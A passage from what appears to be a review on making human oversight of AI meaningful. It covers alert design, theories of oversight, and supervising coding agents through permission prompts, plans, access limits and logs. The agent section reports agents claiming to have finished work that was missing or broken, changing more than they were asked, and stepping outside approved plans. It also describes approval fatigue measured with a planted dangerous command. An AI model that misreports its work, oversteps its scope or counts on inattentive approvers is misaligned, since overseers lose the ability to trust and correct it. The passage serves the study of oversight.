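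Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* mentions three forcing designs that did not reduce bias when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjusting for people's traits and the task, the researchers found the assumptions group less accurate than people who answered no questions. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would have picked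 the one that did worse on over-reliance.

### Alert thresholds and alarm fatigue

A tool that detects bleeds gives each scan a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false flags. After many false flags, people respond less to every flag, including the correct ones, which is called alarm fatigue. The threshold that performs best when the software is tested alone may therefore work badly for the person using it.

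The next table extends the invented example of 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed. The middle row uses the figures from the earlier sections. The other two rows are based on the assumption that the radiologist dismisses more correct flags when more of the flags are false.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Correct flags she dismisses | Flagged bleeds she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
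| High | 85 | 10 | 2 | 83 |
| Middle | 95 | 45 | 10 | 85 |
| Low | 98 | 180 | 25 | 73 |

At the low threshold, the software finds the most bleeds but the radiologist acts on the fewest. A real hospital would have to measure how her dismissals change with the threshold, which a vendor can't do by testing the software alone.

The same setting also produces a larger share of false flags where bleeds are rarer. On a ward where only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the tool would flag 19 of those and 49 clean ones, so almost three flags in four would be false. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may also unconsciously change how readily they call something abnormal when AI gathers the suspicious images into one list.

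The wording of an alert also affects people's decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. But if flags are easier to resist, people may also resist them when they are right.

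Pop-ups that require users to pause or give a reason are also alerts. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, and links this to alert fatigue among doctors. A hospital therefore has to limit its use of the measures in the last two subsections, just as it limits its alarms.

### Undo and stop controls

An undo control reverses an action, and a stop control prevents further ones. Experiments on AI advice have tested these controls much less than explanations, so the case for them rests mainly on evidence from accidents and on common sense.

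Undo works only if someone notices the mistake while it is still reversible. If the CT software wrongly sends a scan to the bottom of the list, the radiologist can move it back up, but the patient has already waited the extra hour. Correcting a signed report doesn't reverse an operation that a surgeon has already performed because of it. Designers can limit how much harm accumulates before anyone notices, for instance by setting a maximum waiting time for every scan, whatever its score.

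A stop control should leave people able to carry on safely after they use it. When the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the 737 MAX's cut-off switches, they were left with a hand wheel that was too hard to turn. If the radiologist switches off a faulty CT tool, her list of scans should go back to its order of arrival, and she needs enough time to read the scans in that order.

Timing also limits what a control can do. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of people who review an AI system's conversations afterwards. These reviewers can only influence what the system does next, and they may never find out whether they had any effect.

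### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues followed eight people in that position for three months. They were tutors on a university statistics course in Germany, where 159 students used an AI assistant for their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved.

The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but most found the job dull and could not tell whether it achieved anything. They read similar conversations repeatedly, did not know whether their comments changed the assistant, and had no contact with the students they were supposed to be helping. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed having criticised a behaviour in one chat and then its opposite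 in another.

In week nine the researchers made six changes.

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for conversations | Let tutors choose what to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| Page for sharing chats | Connect tutors with each other | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on tutors' feedback | Show them how they were doing | Welcome, but too infrequent |
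| Assistant revised in line with their feedback | Show that their work had an effect | Welcome, but it happened only once |
| Messages to students | Connect tutors with students | Little connection, as students could not reply, though some tutors used it to correct mistakes directly |
| Save for later | Let tutors postpone a review | Little needed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

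Tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, and no interface could truthfully have reassured them, because the lecturer had let their feedback change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues similarly conclude that an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but that someone has to decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation makes that decision.

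The study is small, had no comparison group and gave the tutors only about three weeks with the new interface. In the final questionnaire, only one tutor rated the task as more sociable than before, despite the tutors' praise for the sharing page. The researchers studied how the work felt and did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The study is still useful evidence about a kind of boredom that an hour-long experiment can't reproduce.

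### Redesigning the CT screen

The design below applies all this to the radiologist's screen and follows a scan from its arrival to the patient's eventual diagnosis. Nobody has tested the parts together, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The scan first joins the worklist. The software still moves likely bleeds to the top, because minutes matter, but no scan waits longer than a fixed limit. It also places a few unflagged scans near the top so that the radiologist doesn't expect every scan there to show a bleed. The concern about sorted lists supports adding these scans, but that concern hasn't been confirmed, and each added scan delays the urgent ones behind it.

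The doctor usually sees the software's marks as soon as she opens a scan, but on a random tenth of scans the screen hides them until she has clicked "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". This keeps her in practice and gives the hospital a record of her unaided judgement, which it can use to work out whether her reviews help. Requiring her to answer first on every scan would be hard to justify, because doctors did no better overall when they went first and this tool errs on only 5% of scans.

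A flag appears as an outline with the words "possible blood here". The outline is quick to check. As in the emergency experiment, the wording describes a finding without telling her what to do. The flag omits a paragraph of reasoning because the experiments suggest that including one would make her more likely to agree whether or not the flag was right.

The screen replaces "68% confidence" with a statement that about seven in ten flags at this hospital turned out to be bleeds last quarter. Warren and colleagues' interviews suggest that a bare percentage would confuse people, but this replacement is an informed guess. The figure should disappear after a software update until the hospital has new results. Unflagged scans get no green tick, because a few of them contain a bleed and a tick would encourage the clinician to skim.

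She can add a finding with one click. To dismiss a flag, she has to say what she thinks the spot is, such as calcium or a blur from movement, and a colleague then checks it quickly. The student experiment supports asking for reasons, and the lack of detail in the students' answers is a reason to require specific ones. Dismissing a flag should take more effort than adding a finding because a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm. In the example, she dismisses 50 flags per 1,000 scans. At 20 seconds each, giving reasons takes about 17 minutes. Giving one for every scan would take about five and a half hours, and she would soon fall back on generic answers such as "looks fine".

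The hospital sets the tool's threshold separately for each ward, after measuring how staff respond to it. A radiologist can reopen any case, which alerts the doctor treating the patient. She can also switch the tool off for her own list, and doing so reports a possible fault to the senior radiologist. These controls are based on reasoning and past accidents.

Weeks later, the screen shows her the outcomes of the cases on which she and the software disagreed. The best arguments for this are the tutors' frustration and the lack of any other way for her to learn which of her dismissals were mistakes. The senior radiologist who audits the tool gets a filter like the tutors' and a note of what changed after each fault report.

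Training should include examples of the tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions in their mammogram experiment correct to establish the system's credibility. A vendor who demonstrates only successes builds credibility in much the same way.

### What the screen cannot settle

On a night with 100 scans, this design would require about five second opinions. Changing the interface can't supply a second reader, so if the radiologist is alone in the department, either about five patients wait until morning or the hospital drops the rule.

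Time pressure can make the other measures ineffective even if they stay on the screen. Hiding the marks and requiring reasons would together add only about half an hour per 1,000 scans if each first look took ten seconds. But a hospital that ranks its staff by scans per hour gives them a reason to click "unsure" on every first look and "calcium" on every dismissal. They would have far more at stake than the students who repeated one phrase. The hospital's records would then show a careful process that hadn't taken place.

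Some of the most important settings involve authority, such as who may change the threshold and whether a junior doctor can switch off a tool the hospital has just bought. If she has to justify every disagreement to the manager who chose the software, she will probably disagree less, even if the button for doing so is easy to find. She will also stop filing fault reports if the vendor doesn't act on them.

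## What makes human oversight meaningful

A hospital can appoint someone to oversee an AI system and give her a well-designed interface, but her oversight will achieve little if she lacks the time, authority or motivation to do it well. Many policies try to prevent this by requiring "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, but few define those words.

Roughly, oversight is meaningful when the people assigned to it can recognise that something is going wrong, have the power, time and will to act, and reduce harm by acting. The main accounts overlap on most of this but differ in focus, as one covers the whole system and the people behind it, another the individual overseer's position, and a third the results.

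### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Having a person in the loop didn't seem to be enough, because her whole task might be to press a button whenever a light came on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions a system must meet to be under such control.

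The first condition is tracking, which requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The system would have behaved differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. A weapon that destroys a truck full of soldiers meets this condition only if it would not have destroyed a truck full of children.

A system's good record doesn't prove that it meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

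The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will use it sensibly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

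Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine as it works. If an automated car can't cope with cyclists, a city can help it meet the tracking condition by giving it a separate lane. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon and is therefore to blame for the attack.

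The account also does not specify whose reasons the system should track. A benefits agency may want to cut spending, while claimants want it to judge their cases correctly. Someone has to decide which reasons count before anyone can say whether the agency's software responds to them.

### Four conditions for an overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

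| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a radiologist could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her corrections never reach the patient's record |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including what she could do and what would follow | Nobody told her about last night's software update |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any course of action open to her and carry it through | The work is so dull that she can't keep her mind on it |
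| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks while giving other interests due weight | She mainly wants to clear her list before the weekend |

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Effectiveness is then moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that an overseer without power or knowledge isn't morally responsible for a failure, whatever her job description says. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal rule.)

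The conditions affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less closely connected to a drone crash than those with one. A measure that supports one condition can undermine another. Requiring an overseer to explain her decisions may make her more attentive, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may accept doubtful outputs.

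Intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfair software. Her two jobs conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines having judges oversee the decision-support tools they themselves use, which might create a related problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

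The definition relies heavily on words such as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues chose such words deliberately, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of power and knowledge, but they don't say how much is enough. After an accident, a critic can nearly always argue that the overseer didn't know enough. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for setting up oversight than as a way to judge it after something has gone wrong.

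### Oversight as a layer around the task

Gaube and colleagues look at the whole organisation around the overseer. In their definition, oversight should reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level, and people should intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

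The framework separates two layers. The task layer contains the work, which in the CT example means the diagnosis, the software, the radiologist and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer surrounds it and includes the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for drift, the software that records cases for them, and the hours the hospital sets aside for oversight. One person can belong to both layers. A radiologist who corrects a wrong output is also overseeing the system, and she adds to that oversight when she reports a pattern of similar errors.

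Oversight usually has at least three levels. At the real-time level, for example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. At the systemic level, a developer looks across many patients, notices that the software has become less accurate and retrains it. At the compliance level, an officer enforces the law or the hospital's contract, for instance by using patient reports to demand retraining.

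At every level, people have to monitor before they can usefully intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. All three conditions failed at Three Mile Island. To intervene, the overseer must also be able to act, and a useful action must be feasible at that moment.

The framework's three grades of effectiveness (handover, error detection and synergy) need different evidence. A hospital that relies on handover has to show that its staff can read scans safely when the software fails, perhaps by switching it off for a day. For error detection, the hospital needs to know what share of the software's mistakes its staff catch. For synergy, it has to compare radiologists' performance with the software against that of each alone.

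An overseer can catch most of the software's mistakes and still not meet the definition, if they also wrongly change an even larger number of correct answers, as one radiologist did in the earlier examples.

Judging oversight by results avoids arguments about what counts as sufficient knowledge, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the overseer. It also leaves out reasons for human involvement other than preventing harm. For example, a defendant might want a judge to hear her case even if software would give her the same sentence.

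### Four hard cases

An officer at a benefits agency can overturn any decision the software makes, but she has to review 2,880 claims in an eight-hour shift, or one every ten seconds. She has causal power but, for most claims, knows too little to use it. The tracing condition might still hold, because the manager who set the pace may fully understand the software and know that people will blame him for its effects. A system can therefore be traceable to a responsible person even when the officer reviewing its decisions is not an effective safeguard.

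Ten seconds is enough for some checks, such as whether the name on a claim matches the name on the bank account. For harder checks, the agency could send her only the most doubtful 5% of claims. She would then have 144 to read in the same hours, with 200 seconds for each. Sterz and colleagues include this kind of preselection among the measures that can help. The other 2,736 claims would go through without review, so the plan depends on how well the agency can pick out the doubtful ones.

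An officer may have time to read every claim carefully but no power to stop anything, and nobody opens the comments she writes. Sterz and colleagues call her a "mere observer". If her screen has an "object" button that changes nothing, they call the button a pseudo-option. She fails their test however good her judgement is.

An overseer who cannot stop the software herself may still be a useful part of a larger arrangement if her comments reach someone who can suspend it. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and passing it up as interventions. Her usefulness then depends on how quickly the other person acts compared with how quickly the harm occurs. A reply within a week may be fine for a tax refund but too late for a rent payment due on Friday.

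Some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who always agrees because the system is always right would fail that standard, even though every override would have introduced a mistake. She may well meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but no one could tell from her record, because a colleague who clicked "agree" without reading would have the same one.

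Following the idea behind tracking, a better test is whether the reviewer would have disagreed if the system had been wrong. The agency can check this by planting a few errors and removing them before they affect anyone. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all five planted errors only about 1% of the time, whereas one who never reads the claims would always miss them. Five errors are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't reading the claims, but too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

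"Always right" is also only a provisional description, because a system that errs once in every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If the system never made mistakes, the reviewer's work would prevent no harm and would fail a test based on results. Since nobody can be sure of that in advance, her work resembles insurance, and its value depends on how bad an undetected failure would be and what her time costs.

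*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is final, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. An auditor who sees only total figures for radiology scans is a second-degree overseer. She can't help the current patient, but she may notice problems that no radiologist could see from single scans, such as a slow decline in accuracy or a higher error rate for women than for men.

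The problems the auditor can see depend on how the hospital adds up the figures. Suppose that last year the software missed 40 of 800 bleeds at the main site and 10 of 200 at a branch clinic, and this year it missed 10 of 800 and 40 of 200. The total is 50 missed bleeds out of 1,000 in both years, but the miss rate at the branch has risen from 5% to 20%. If she sees only the totals, the auditor can oversee the hospital's average performance but can't protect patients at the branch. A person's oversight can therefore be effective for some risks and not others.

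### Green's case against human oversight policies

All these accounts describe what oversight would have to be like. Ben Green, whose experiment with Chen tested risk scores for criminal defendants, doubts that governments can expect to get it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and made an argument that runs as follows:

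1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do the overseeing that these policies call for.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.
4. So before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight of it works.

Green defines oversight narrowly, as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 require human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

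### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green argues that agencies can avoid laws that restrict solely automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but someone the decision has already harmed must know about this right and use it.

People who are given discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

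The documents that call for meaningful oversight suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it, and should weigh all the relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree, but the earlier experiments showed that neither explanations nor training reliably gets reviewers to do the other two.

This evidence shows that oversight often fails, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Green accepts that research may improve oversight, and mentions an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare algorithm's errors. In the pooled experiments described earlier, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better judges than the AI.

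In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein (2026) agrees that the empirical record is poor but objects to generalising from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". Goldenfein argues that the law uses overseers as final decision-makers, as operators of a system and as inputs to a supply chain, and that these three roles have different working arrangements and consequences for accountability. If so, an experiment on people who make final decisions may reveal little about people who operate a machine.

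Green's conclusion holds despite these objections because it depends only on the weaker premise that oversight works in some places and fails in others. Given that premise, an agency can't assume that its own oversight works, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence.

### A human presence as cover

The third premise is about what happens when people believe in oversight that doesn't work. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew that the tool might be inaccurate or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to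 use it if it may not change any.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since a score could change the outcome in close cases and make no difference in this one. But the court's safeguard requires judges to know how much the score has influenced them. Green cites evidence that people often don't notice this influence, which is a better objection than the contradiction.

Agencies can also praise a system while playing down its role. Austria's public employment service defended an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) named this sort of reassurance after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In humanwashing, the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe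 without revealing what the human does.

Wilson and colleagues partly blame the "in the loop" metaphor. In a control loop, such as the one Sheridan drew for remotely operated robots, information flows to the operator and her commands flow back to the machine. But someone whose coworkers keep her "in the loop" only receives information. A company can use the phrase in the second sense and let customers assume the first. It may also have a legal motive for using the phrase, because some protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement.

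Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence for it. They say that if no effect is evident, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. This is a good question to ask a vendor, but it is a rough test because an attentive reviewer would also fail it if the system had not yet made a mistake. A vendor can give a much better answer by planting errors and reporting how many the reviewer caught than by citing only the reviewer's job title.

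Goldenfein's account helps explain why oversight remains popular despite its poor record. Oversight lets an organisation manage compliance, efficiency and liability together, and can do so even if it catches few errors. The overseer is also a convenient person to blame when something goes wrong.

Green also objects that good oversight can make an unjust system more accurate and therefore harder to oppose. Green considers police facial recognition unjust in itself, so better checking of its matches wouldn't make it just. Someone who thinks the police should have the technology would count the better checking as a gain. This objection depends on a judgement about the system's purpose, which evidence about overseers can't settle.

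### Evidence before use

Green proposes replacing a general requirement for human oversight with a two-stage procedure for algorithms in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances.

If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules, the agency could automate most of it, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone when the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision needs a lot of discretion, or when the rules are clear but the algorithm is unreliable, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

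The agency would then test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the staff who would use it. If the results were good, it would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

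One difficulty is that the procedure puts the burden of proof only on the new system. Officials who now decide unaided don't have to show that they decide well, and Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than they do. During a year of tests and hearings, those officials would go on making the same mistakes. The procedure is easiest to defend where a wrong decision does serious damage that is hard to reverse, or where nobody can show that the present way of deciding is worse.

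Laux supports the demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but testing whether overseers protect fundamental rights requires agreement on what a fair outcome is. A report full of figures could give the false impression that this question is settled.

### Several people instead of one

Green's second premise concerns the person who reviews individual decisions, so it largely does not apply to the systemic and compliance levels of Gaube and colleagues' framework. Green's own proposal would strengthen both levels. An auditor who finds that the CT software fails at one branch can have it switched off there, even if every radiologist at the branch trusted it too much.

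Adding overseers doesn't always improve oversight. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together miss only 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% if they both overlook the same errors. In Skitka and colleagues' study, two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone, which suggests that real teams can be closer to the second case. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they also found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Another overseer helps most when she sees different information and has a clearly separate job.

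Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows a remedy from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and limited terms of office. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions (limits on their powers), justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

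Periodical mandates would limit how long an auditor works for the same company. This rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire her again. But it also removes people just as they have learned how a system works, so Laux suggests combining it with a minimum standard of competence. Collective decisions make it harder for one corrupt or careless person to determine the outcome, which is one reason for having twelve jurors.

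### Relations between people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that an overseer's expertise develops and survives through her dealings with other people, so the quality of oversight depends on her relations with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect. Most research instead treats expertise as something an individual has and applies to the machine.

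A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan might once have asked a colleague. If the software gives her a confident score, she may not ask, and then both of them lose a chance to learn. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to that may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. The study is weaker evidence about CT software, which produces scores and doesn't affirm users' judgements.

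Relations with developers matter because users and developers each know things that the other doesn't. For example, a radiologist knows that patients with a certain type of skull clip keep setting off false alarms, and the developer knows how to change the training data. The people affected also know things that others don't. A benefits claimant may be the only person who can tell that the software has confused her with someone with the same name.

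This account explains failures that a checklist for one overseer could miss, but it is harder to turn into a rule. A regulator can check whether a hospital has a stop button more easily than whether its radiologists talk to one another. The account also partly conflicts with Laux's proposals, because rotation breaks up the long working relationships that Banks values, and close relations with a developer may make an auditor too friendly. A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by treating the roles differently. Its radiologists should know the developer's engineers well enough to call them about a strange result, while the auditor who decides whether the software stays in use should be independent of both groups.

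## Overseeing AI agents that act over many steps

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to follow many small actions, some of which take effect before she has understood them. A radiologist who checks CT software, by contrast, judges one answer about one patient, and the diagnosis waits until she signs it. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development, where agents that write and run code are in everyday use.

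Suppose a developer at the hospital asks a coding agent to speed up the program that displays the radiologists' worklist. The agent might read 40 files, change six, install a package from the internet, run the program's tests and delete some old records to free up space. The developer can review the changed files afterwards and restore the earlier versions, but she can't recover the records unless somebody kept a copy. She may not even learn of the deletion from reading the new code.

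Errors also accumulate over many steps, so an error rate that is acceptable for a single answer can be too high for a long task. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, an agent would finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Agents can succeed much more often than this, because they correct some of their mistakes and many others are harmless.

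Mitchell and colleagues mention that when several agents divide up the work, one may fail to pass on information another needs. A person who watched either agent alone might see nothing wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that testing before release can't replace supervision, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take.

### An attention budget

If eight agents each make 30 requests an hour, their supervisor receives 240, which leaves 15 seconds for each even if she does nothing else. If a real check takes a minute, she can check at most 60 an hour, or a quarter of them.

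She could instead have software pick out the riskiest tenth. Reviewing those 24 requests would take her 24 minutes an hour. The share of dangerous requests she catches is then the share the software sends her multiplied by the share of those she recognises. The next table assumes she recognises 80% of the dangerous requests she spends a minute on.

| What she checks | Time per hour | Dangerous requests that reach her | Dangerous requests she catches |
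|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter | 60 minutes | 25% | 20% |
| The riskiest tenth, with good sorting | 24 minutes | 90% | 72% |
| The riskiest tenth, with poor sorting | 24 minutes | 50% | 40% |

Even poor sorting lets the reviewer catch twice as many problems in less than half the time. But with this sorting she can't catch more than 50% of the problems, however careful she is, because she never sees the rest. Much of the oversight now depends on the sorting software and on whoever chose and tested it.

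The 24 minutes are also split up. If the requests arrive evenly, she gets one every two and a half minutes and has 90 seconds between checks, which is too short for most other work. Batching the requests would give her longer stretches between checks but keep the agents waiting.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt puts the user in the loop by making the agent stop and ask her to approve or reject its next action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the most common safeguard, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions.

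The drawback is approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do push back at times, though they may simply prefer another approach.

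Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one (approving it did no harm). Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor of eight agents would reach 50 prompts in less than 13 minutes.

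The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better on code they care about. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

But developers' own accounts suggest the same. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. How carefully someone reads the code is therefore a poor predictor of how carefully they check the agent's actions.

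Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

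These answers describe habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. It is harder to defend among the 21% who often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files this way. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check, and propose testing whether a preview of an action's effects would improve decisions.

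### Plans, limits and records

A supervisor who approves a plan in advance makes one decision instead of dozens. If each of the eight agents submits one plan an hour and a plan takes three minutes to read, she again spends 24 minutes an hour, and she also sees how the steps fit together. But an agent may do something that wasn't in the plan.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned together with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, citing these interviews, add that developers assumed the agent would follow its plan. A plan protects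 users better if software blocks any step outside it until they approve that step.

Check-ins at milestones are a compromise for users between approving one plan and answering hundreds of prompts. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred milestone check-ins, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey measured what users prefer, which may differ from what catches the most mistakes.

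Limits on an agent's access work even when nobody is watching it. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task requires. An agent without access to patient records, for example, can't delete them. Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on managing agents, and 53% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey restricted their agents' access. But someone has to set up the limits and change them as the task changes. Users who find a control inconvenient may turn it off, as they do with permission prompts in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions.

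An activity log lets people reconstruct what an agent did, but only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. If an agent deletes something, the person repairing the damage can use the log to see what to restore, although the log can't prevent the deletion. The hospital's auditor can also use it to look for patterns across many tasks.

Few people have time to read a full log, so a summary is more practical. But a summary written by the agent is a weak safeguard, because 41% of the developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log. Software can do part of this, for example by confirming that the agent ran the tests it reported.

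### Watching and interrupting

As users gain experience, many move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's repost of the same research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

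Experienced users may have learned when to step in. They may also have had more mistakes to interrupt, because they no longer stopped them at the prompt. Without knowing which interruptions came in time, nobody can tell from these counts whether the experienced users supervised better.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

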